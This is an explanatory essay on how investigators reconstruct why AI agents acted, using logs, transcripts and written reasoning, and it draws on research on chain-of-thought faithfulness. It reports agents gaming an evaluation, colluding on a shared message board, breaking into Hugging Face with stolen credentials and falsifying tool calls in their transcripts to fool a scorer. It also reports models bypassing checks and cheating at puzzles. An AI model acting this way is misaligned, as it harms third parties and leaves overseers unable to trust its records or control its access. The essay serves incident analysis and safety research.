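# Explaining why an AI agent acted when its internal states were not recorded

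## What an agent leaves behind, and what "why" can mean

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task in text, and the model responds with a request to use a tool, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes again. Agents write software, make purchases and compile research, and some do damage in the process. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made changes that left the computer unusable.

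After an incident like that, somebody has to work out why the agent did it. This work has no settled name. Ezell and colleagues call it incident analysis, while *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a research post on the same problem, calls it model forensics. Investigators can read the logs, read any reasoning the agent wrote before it acted, question the agent, or run the model again in the same situation or a slightly different one. They normally can't inspect the computation that produced the act, because nobody stored it. How much they can learn from the other methods depends on which records survive and on what they mean by "why", since the word covers several questions.

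### One step of a run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow a single step from start to finish.

The step starts in the harness, the program around the model. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given to produce its next output. For Codex, that means general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the current folder, the user's request, and everything that has happened in the run so far. Codex sends these as a list, and OpenAI's server arranges the list into the final prompt and controls the content of one message in it. So even a harness that saves everything it sends may not have an exact record of what the model received. Still, most of this is ordinary text and easy to store. The stored text of a run (instructions, the model's output,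 tool calls and their results) is called the transcript.

In a long run, the context stops matching the transcript, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes) and the history has to be shortened. Codex does this automatically past a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that the model itself writes on the server to replace the older turns. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another option, in which a developer has the server clear old tool results before the prompt reaches the model. An investigator with a perfect transcript can therefore still be wrong about what was in the model's context at a given step. For example, a warning that the agent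 read at step 5 may still be in the log but no longer be in the context at step 30.

Next the model computes. It passes the context through its layers and produces, for each token, a large array of numbers, its internal states. If the decision left a trace anywhere, it was there. The server may reuse some of this work on the next call to save time, but ordinary logs leave the numbers out and the system soon discards them. (Someone who holds the exact text and the exact model can compute them again, at least approximately, so losing the text is probably the worse loss.)

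The computation ends in a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If z(i) is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the standard rule is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T), summing over every token k.

If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 7 times as likely as the other to be drawn at a temperature of 1, and about 55 times as likely at 0.5. A twenty-token command takes twenty such draws, each conditional on the tokens before it. The transcript shows which token was drawn each time, but usually not how likely the alternatives were.

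Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token, an ordinary server can give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which an open-weight model, at this setting, answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". They differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order depended on how many requests the server was handling together, which depended on how busy it was. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Other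 people's requests can therefore be part of why a hosted model produced a given token, and no transcript includes them.

Many models write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning is the record an investigator would most like to have, but it is mostly unavailable outside the company that runs the model. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of a Claude model. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but with recent models they get no readable reasoning unless they ask for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company doesn't expose raw reasoning either, and it provides summaries only on request. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs on his computer and finding a 600-character signature but no text. The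 signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. It may be worth preserving because Anthropic's server can decrypt it, even though the user can't read it.

If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs it. The tool, or the system it acted on, may keep a tool log, which is its own record of commands and their effects. These logs vary widely in detail. The state of the world when the call ran, such as what a file contained or what a web page showed, tends to be lost. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for re-creating an incident, and warns that even these may not be enough if the agent was using live outside services.

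Finally, the harness adds the tool's result to the context and the loop repeats. In Codex, each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the previous one, so unless the history has been shortened, a saved context contains all the earlier ones.

An investigator also needs to know which model and which harness were running, and the product name alone doesn't identify them. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three separate changes to the software around its coding agent, Claude Code, without changing the underlying model, and users complained about quality for six weeks. Each change reached a different group of users at a different time (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality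 reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made the model "seem forgetful and repetitive". Someone with only the transcript of such a session would probably have blamed the model.

Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The paper recommends that incident reports give the exact version of the model and system, the temperature, and the random seed, which is the number the software uses to generate its random draws.

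### The database example

The following case is invented and simpler than most real ones. A company asks a coding agent to make some failing tests pass on a staging server, a copy of its systems where engineers try out changes. At step 31, the agent runs a command that deletes the production database, the live one the company's customers depend on.

The tool log covers all 31 steps, but it holds only the commands and their exit codes, which show whether each command succeeded. It might show that the agent opened a file at step 12, but not what the file contained. The text of the transcript survives only for steps 20 to 31, and nobody kept the agent's reasoning for any step.

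Three explanations compete:

- The agent mistook production for staging. It meant to reset a test database and had the wrong one.
- The agent obeyed an instruction to clean up old databases, which it had read somewhere in the lost steps.
- The agent knew that this was production and went ahead anyway, perhaps because deleting the database was a quick way to get the tests to pass.

The command and the exit code are the same in all three. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* states the general problem as "Behavior underdetermines motivation," and describes a rough experiment that isolates it. An agent is told to pay back a friend. In one version, its instructions include a covert second job, sending money to an address one letter different from the friend's. In the other, the researchers let the model do the honest job and then edit the record so that the wrong spelling appears throughout.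 Both records end with a payment to the wrong address, but only one of the agents was following covert instructions. The researchers wanted a method of investigation that would incriminate that agent and clear the other.

The company's best response depends on which explanation is right. If the agent confused two servers, clearer names, separate passwords and a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them would help a lot. If it obeyed a stray line in a file, the company has to review what its agents read and whose instructions they follow. If it knowingly worked against a restriction, the filter is less reliable, because the agent may look for a way around it.

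### Three questions in one

Someone who asks "Why did it delete the database?" may want to know what in the context triggered the act. The answer would be a piece of text, such as an error message, a line in a file or the wording of the task. They may also want to know what the agent believed and what it was trying to achieve, or what in the model's training left it prone to act like this in such a situation.

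Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. For example, in 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a malicious email with hidden instructions get the assistant to reveal confidential data. The trigger is broadly clear, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public record doesn't settle whether the model failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied. They say investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to find out.

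Even the developer may be unable to answer the training question. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company had all its training records, but it offered only a hypothesis, quoted in the same paper, that several changes "which had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the flattery in combination.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes in a similar way, into contextual factors, cognitive errors and system factors. These categories match the three questions only loosely, because they count the standing instructions and the harness as system factors, although both affect the agent through the context. On their account, the cognitive error comes last in the chain and results from the context and the system. That seems right for the database too. The explanations on the list answer different questions and can overlap. For example, an agent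 that read a clean-up instruction may also have believed it was on staging. In that case the instruction was the trigger and the mix-up was the belief, and it would be pointless to argue over which was the real cause.

People judge whether an agent was at fault mostly by what it believed and what it was trying to do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines an act as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent and proceeded. By this definition, the mix-up is clearly a mistake, and going ahead in the knowledge that it was production is misalignment if the agent also knew the company would object. Obeying the clean-up instruction could be either, depending on whether the agent thought the instruction expressed what the company wanted.

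The post concedes that there may not always be a fact about what a model "knew". One part of a model might drive an act while another part represents the act as bad. The post therefore treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour across many contexts, and leaves aside whether anything inside the model resembles a human intention. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws that an observer can see in the output or behaviour, without implying a human-like mental state.

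### One run and the general tendency

A drawback of defining a motivation as whatever explains behaviour across many contexts is that a statement about an agent's motive is then partly about runs other than the one under investigation. "The agent deleted the database at step 31 because it took the server for staging" is a claim about one past event, while "This model tends to confuse servers when their names are alike" is about what the model does in general. People very easily shift from one kind of claim to the other.

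A coding task in the same post shows the gap. The researchers asked a model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. Errors already in the library made the check fail, which blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, when it could have fixed the errors. That figure describes a tendency across runs, but doesn't explain why the model cheated in some and not in others. Part of the difference may be chance in how tokens were sampled, just as nothing about Feynman separated the eight answers that said "New York City" from the other 992.

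A model's tendencies also depend on the setting. The researchers found that another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, often cheated at puzzles and that prompting did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when they had it play against a human. A claim that a model cheats should therefore specify the setting. The database case involves at least two separate general claims, one about how often the model would issue that command from the exact context of step 31 and one about how often it does such things in ordinary work.

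The company may reasonably want to know all of this. Whether to keep using the agent depends mostly on its tendencies, while what to tell the customers who lost their data depends on what happened at step 31. A rare act can also have a definite cause. If the model would delete the database in one run out of a thousand, an engineer who runs it fifty times has about a 95% chance of seeing no deletion. The engineer would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent must have read something strange in the lost steps.

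## Rebuilding the sequence of events from logs and transcripts

Before investigators can explain why an agent acted, they have to establish what it did and in what order. That takes five steps: collecting records from independent systems, putting them on a common clock, matching each recorded effect to the action that caused it, estimating how much is missing, and checking whether anyone has tampered with the surviving records. Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins do much the same, but an agent's transcript, if it survives, also shows what the agent had read before each action and sometimes what it wrote to itself about that action.

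In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used these methods to reconstruct the attack without access to the agents' reasoning. Independent researchers later reconstructed it with that access and reached a different view of the agents' goals.

### Which records bear on which causes

It helps to know beforehand what to collect. Ezell and colleagues pair each of their three kinds of cause with the records that could reveal it, roughly as follows:

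| Kind of cause | What it includes | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, the harness | Logs of each harness component, system documentation, lists of changes between versions |
| Contextual factors | The wording of the task, the tools, the information the agent could or couldn't reach | User prompts, web pages and other outside text, tool versions, tool errors, the state of each tool |
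| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | Written reasoning, the model's responses and actions |

The records in the last row can also help with the other two kinds of cause, but little else helps with cognitive errors. The paper distinguishes several types of these errors. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website may overlook code that already does part of the job, which is a failure of observation. It may not grasp that a subscription means charging the customer every month, which is a failure of understanding. Building its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists would be a bad decision, and leaving out the error handling would be a fault in execution.

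The paper's table lists user prompts and outside information as evidence for contextual factors only, which seems too narrow. The text an agent read also matters for cognitive errors, because investigators can't show that an agent overlooked a warning unless they have the warning, though they need other evidence as well to prove the error.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to store the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model, with timestamps and identifiers. They also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They suggest keeping logs for longer where agents do riskier work, like helping with financial decisions. Their work gives an investigator hypotheses and a list of records to ask for, but much less help in choosing between two hypotheses that fit the same records. They admit that they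 discuss cognitive errors only at a high level because the science of how agents process information is young.

### The attack as Hugging Face saw it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, only days after the company detected the intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events. It set AI agents to read the log, and within hours it had a timeline, a list of the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoy activity. (It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It ended up running an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.)

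The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the attack using many short-lived sandboxes, the closed-off environments where agents run their code. It didn't know which model the system used, and the disclosure suggests no motive.

OpenAI disclosed its side of the incident on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. A week later Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed". According to a passage from Hugging Face's account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions that the agent took between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions were recovered from logs that the agent left on a sandbox it was using.

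By then Hugging Face knew that the attacker had been taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. It believed the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by stealing the test's solutions. This explanation relied heavily on what the company had since learned about the attacker's task. Before that, it had used 17,000 events to reconstruct much of the attacker's route but had not publicly offered a motive.

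Hugging Face also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because every destructive command it sent to the cloud service included a setting that makes the service simulate the action instead of performing it (Fortune, 2026). This inference is closer to the evidence than the one about stolen solutions, because the setting appears in the commands. It could still be wrong, since an agent that intended a real deletion might sensibly simulate it first.

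### What the agents' transcripts added

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had much more evidence for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and how risky they are, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August working with transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

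In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't let anyone in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them apart. But the agents all installed software from the same internal repository, and one of them, stuck on an impossible task, noticed that it could leave messages there for the others. Roughly 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

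Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They kept working after that because they had concluded, from the paper that describes ExploitGym, that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they had computed.

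This mistake led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked and so how to fool it. A log of commands could not have shown this motive, because an agent would use the same command to download a private dataset whether it wanted the answers or hints about the scorer.

To see how common this motive was, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, in the hour when the most agents joined, and label every reason each agent gave. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or the records of other runs. It also found that 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, 25 hoped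 to reset their target program, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

Each agent received more than three and a half of these labels on average, so they don't show which reason was decisive. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. They also think the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of another run for its answers, for clues about the scorer, or for both.

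So Hugging Face was right that the agents were trying to cheat. Its claim about the solutions was not plainly wrong, but it probably mistook the secondary aim for the main one.

The label for helping others applied to only 21 of the 100, although Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination among the agents to help their peers and give many examples of agents risking their own tasks for the group. Perhaps agents joined for the scorer and became helpful later, or perhaps the labelling model applied the label strictly. The sample also comes from one hour on one morning, when the attack was already popular, and the agents that started it may have had other reasons.

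The transcripts also contain evidence of what the agents knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers found strong evidence that agents often recognised such behaviour as unintended, and no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Another agent had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did not do so, citing huge ethical risks, but it went on using stolen credentials. This gives some support to Hugging Face's interpretation of the simulated commands as a sign of caution, but it is only one agent, and the researchers found that ethical worries rarely changed what agents did.

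All of this largely assumes that the written reasoning is accurate, which is a separate problem. It also depends on how well the researchers carried out the five steps, and they had trouble with each one.

### Collecting enough, and from the right places

The two main sources were a copy of the message board, stored in the repository, and the transcripts, stored in OpenAI's own systems. Because they were stored separately, each could be used to check the other.

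The board held about 1.2 million entries, but only about 63,000 were messages in the ordinary sense. More than a million were fragments of some 5,900 files, which agents had split up to fit a length limit.

The researchers first had about 80 transcripts and then about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search was more likely to pick up agents that did something conspicuous. The researchers got a broad set only on the last of their three visits. For that set, OpenAI had selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

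The researchers corrected some errors using the larger set. Messages on the board repeatedly mentioned "PHASEONE", which the researchers had thought was a stage of a large joint project. It was actually an agent's name, usually that of an agent that gave hundreds of assignments to the others. The researchers learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

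### Putting events in order

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct them in the time available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example because it asked its computer for the date. Between two such moments they assumed a steady pace. If the agent saw time t₁ at entry n₁ of its transcript and time t₂ at entry n₂, then an entry n in between gets the time

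t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁).

Suppose an agent saw a clock time of 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:30 at entry 160. The method puts entry 120 at 10:10. But if entry 101 was a command that took 25 minutes to run, entry 120 happened after 10:25.

To measure the error, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had another close by. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions and found the estimates accurate to within a few minutes.

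Timestamp errors of a few minutes hardly affect the outline of a five-day attack, but they can matter a lot for working out who influenced whom. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose method caught on. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the earlier methods failed to spread. One explanation they consider is that the timestamps are wrong and those agents weren't earlier.

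Even a correct order of events doesn't establish what caused them. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, a folder where others could leave it messages. About five hours later a second agent did the same. The second agent's transcript suggests that it came up with the idea independently. It had run into trouble with the number of entries at the top level of the board, and its reasoning led from that problem to a folder as a new convention, with no sign that it knew of the earlier one. Anyone with only the board would assume that it had copied the first agent. Later, a different agent inspected somebody's mailbox about seven minutes after it appeared, remarked on the new convention, and made its own. That is the earliest clear case of copying that the researchers' search found.

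The researchers did this kind of matching on a large scale. For each stretch of transcript, a model picked out the most important messages the agent had written and the most important ones it had read and reacted to. The researchers paired these to follow an idea or an order from one agent to the next. They traced the search for Hugging Face credentials to the board's founder, an agent that had noticed a restricted dataset on the site on 9 July and asked whether anyone could get in. A day later another agent found working credentials. It had probably gone looking for them on a third agent's orders.

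Names were also a difficulty because any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. The researchers weren't sure that a name always meant the same agent until they could trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

### Estimating what is missing

Investigators can estimate how many records were lost by comparing two sources that overlap. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had a model search the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, the model should have found the action behind every message.

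An account based on the early set of 285 transcripts would have left out most of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

With the final set, the model did far better, finding the exact action for 93 of the 100 messages. For another six, it found only the agent that had probably written the message or the script that had sent it. Most of those six came from periods missing from the transcripts, either because the transcripts broke off early or because the agent's environment reset and erased recent events. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of it. A separate estimate, based on the timing of the resets,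 put the loss from resets at 3 to 4%, which agrees fairly well with these figures.

The sample had only 100 messages, so the true share of traceable messages could be anywhere from about 86% to 97% because of sampling error alone. The sample also came from the board, so it doesn't cover what agents did without posting there. Some agents passed messages by other routes, including datasets on Hugging Face, though the researchers think these routes carried a small minority of the traffic.

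One agent wrote two of the sampled messages during a period that a reset later erased from both its transcript and its memory. Its later reasoning shows it finding messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. The reset hadn't touched the board, which held the only remaining record of what happened during that period.

### Checking for falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the transcript shows a command that didn't run as written or a result that the command didn't produce. In one transcript, an agent seems to run a command that would print a certain word, but the recorded result is a different word.

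Agents wanted a way to make a flag look honestly earned because they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts. An investigator who found the altered records without the agents' reasoning would probably assume that the agents were hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely, and weakly, about evading humans.

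Every falsification they found was a small test and easy to recognise, but they may well have missed others. Their first search for deception missed the falsified calls entirely, and the later search that found the 96 missed at least one case they already knew about, by the founder of the board. A thorough enough forgery might leave nothing to find. They doubt this happened because they saw only crude tests, and agents capable of a perfect forgery would probably have left some half-successful ones behind. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to an agent that had practised somewhere else.

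The agents also tried to delete material already in their transcripts. They could reach some logs inside their own environments and often edited them, but a different mechanism had recorded the transcripts that the researchers read. The investigation found no case of an agent changing a past entry in those transcripts.

The board is slightly less reliable evidence. Agents tried to edit or remove messages and, as far as anyone could see, failed. But according to OpenAI, by 19 July the agents had administrator rights to the system that held the board, and OpenAI made its copy on 20 July. The researchers think tampering is unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it, but say they can't rule it out.

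The agents seem not to have altered their recorded reasoning. A search for attempts to do so found none, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen the reasoning too. So in some transcripts the false result appears next to a passage in which the agent expresses delight that the falsification worked. An investigator can't count on finding such a passage. If an agent can access the software that runs its tools, its transcript isn't an independent record of what those tools did, and a log kept by the system the tools connect to is better evidence.

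### Who read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided and wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked samples by hand, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

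One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one incident, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. This habit is a problem when studying motives because it will tend to make them look better than they were.

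GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have caught one. They also worry that reading about agents that colluded could have made the model more likely to collude. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by using an unrelated model, though only because the commercial ones had refused.

The other 95% or so ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The researchers couldn't question it or run it again, so everything they report about its motives comes from text it produced at the time. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board, but the terms of the investigation excluded studying how training had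 produced the behaviour.

OpenAI could also strike non-public information from the report before publication. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so many of the published passages are paraphrases, some of them with parts that the researchers marked as uncertain. They state that, except where the text notes it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. (OpenAI published a report of its own on the same day.)

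### What the database log can settle

The company in the database example has far less evidence. It has no record of the agent's reasoning and has the text of only the last twelve steps.

The company should start with a record that the agent couldn't have altered, such as the database server's log. If that log shows a deletion from the agent's account at the right moment, the company can rule out that an employee or a scheduled job happened to delete the database while the agent was working. It can also rule out that the agent's tool log falsely reports the deletion. The exit code shows that the command succeeded, so the company doesn't need to look for a later event that completed the deletion.

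The surviving text can narrow the possible explanations further. Suppose a tool result at step 27 labelled the server as production. Then the agent had that information four steps before it acted, unless the harness had already cleared the result from the context. This would rule out the explanation that the mix-up happened because the agent had no way of knowing where it was. The agent may still have failed to notice the label or to connect it with the command it was about to run. If no label appears in steps 20 to 31, the agent is somewhat less likely to have known it was on production, though it could have found out earlier, in the lost steps.

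It is also worth looking for the file that the agent opened at step 12, since the company may have an old copy in a backup or in version control. If the file contains an instruction to remove old databases, that instruction may be the trigger in the second explanation. The company would then know that one event came before the other but have no evidence that the first led to the second, much like an investigator of the mailboxes who had only the board. If the file contains no such instruction, the agent may have read one elsewhere in the first 19 steps.

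Signs of care in the commands wouldn't settle the question either. The agent might have checked which tables existed, or simulated the deletion first, as the agents at Hugging Face did with their destructive commands. It could have taken those precautions whether it believed it was resetting a test server or knew what it was about to delete.

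## What the agent's written reasoning is worth as evidence

Wijk and colleagues could tell what the agents wanted from Hugging Face only because the agents had written it down. A model writes such reasoning before it acts, so hindsight can't have influenced it, as it can an answer given afterwards. The reasoning can also help cause what the model does next, because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own reasoning. An investigator should therefore take it seriously, but it may still be incomplete or wrong.

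### Why the reasoning can matter to the act

While a model computes a token, information passes through its layers only from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach the early ones only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that any long enough chain of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the written text at some point. The text serves as the model's working memory, and people can usually read it because models learn from human writing to use words in roughly their ordinary senses.

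Models don't need written reasoning as memory for simple acts, but they often write it anyway. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the useful reasoning seen so far comes from habit and how much from necessity. This matters because training can remove the habit, but a model will still have to write out its reasoning when a task is too hard to do otherwise.

The reasoning can be frank. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". They explain that developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, but the usual training for reasoning models rewards the outcome and does not directly reward or penalize the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

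A model's answer may be fixed before it writes any reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study that found this, and another in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer once the model was 70 to 85% of the way through its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) measured how much answers depended on the reasoning in one family of models. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they depended on it more in a model with 13 billion parameters than in smaller or larger ones. Perhaps the larger models could answer more questions without it.

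Researchers often treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using written reasoning also present it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can check whether reasoning leaves out an influence on the answer only when they already know what that influence was. Turpin and colleagues (2023) created such cases by adding a biasing feature to a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it.

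Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a later version of the design, which works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question with no hint and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count the hint as an influence.
4. In those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

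The disclosure rate is the number of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint, divided by the number of all influenced answers.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint and, as Young reports, found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in the second, nearly twice its earlier rate. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the newer test accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

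How to judge an acknowledgement turns out to matter a lot. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The lowest figure came from a model, Claude Sonnet 4, that judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The highest came from a method that first searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to three other models. Broken down by type of hint, the two methods gave these rates:

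| What the hint claimed | Judged as a reason | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key had revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

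The professor's row is the most useful for an investigator. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the stricter judge didn't count the reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. So an agent may be less likely to leave out an influence entirely than to mention it in passing and then give what looks like an independent argument. If a transcript shows that the agent noticed a suspicious instruction, the investigator still has to work out whether the agent acted on it.

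Chance also affects these rates. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) identifies a flaw in an earlier Anthropic test in which the hint gave the right answer. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same 198 questions without a hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second attempt had included a hint, the test would have counted those 16 answers as influenced by it.

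Young's hints point to wrong answers, which makes a chance match less likely. One kind of hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 of nearly 6,000 runs switched to it. If chance produced about that many switches for every kind of hint, most rows of the table would change little. But chance could account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches that followed the "earlier conversation" hint, and the disclosure rate for that hint, by the stricter method, would be closer to 50% than 35%.

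Reasoning also omits causes in ordinary use, not only when researchers plant hints. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour on naturally occurring prompts and found many cases whose cause was hard to predict even with the reasoning available.

### Tasks that need the reasoning

METR's main objection to the hint experiments is that the hints are too easy to use. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. METR suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

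To test this, METR gave models maths problems they had failed on all ten attempts, along with clues that ranged from trivial to complicated. One clue was an email that required solving a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, then adding 4. METR measured how often a model could work out each clue without written reasoning, and classed the clue as needing reasoning if the model succeeded 1% of the time or less.

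METR also relaxed the standard for disclosure, so the reasoning passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. For example, a model given the clue "7 + 8 × 2" might write that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. This would misstate where the idea came from, but a reader could still follow the calculation.

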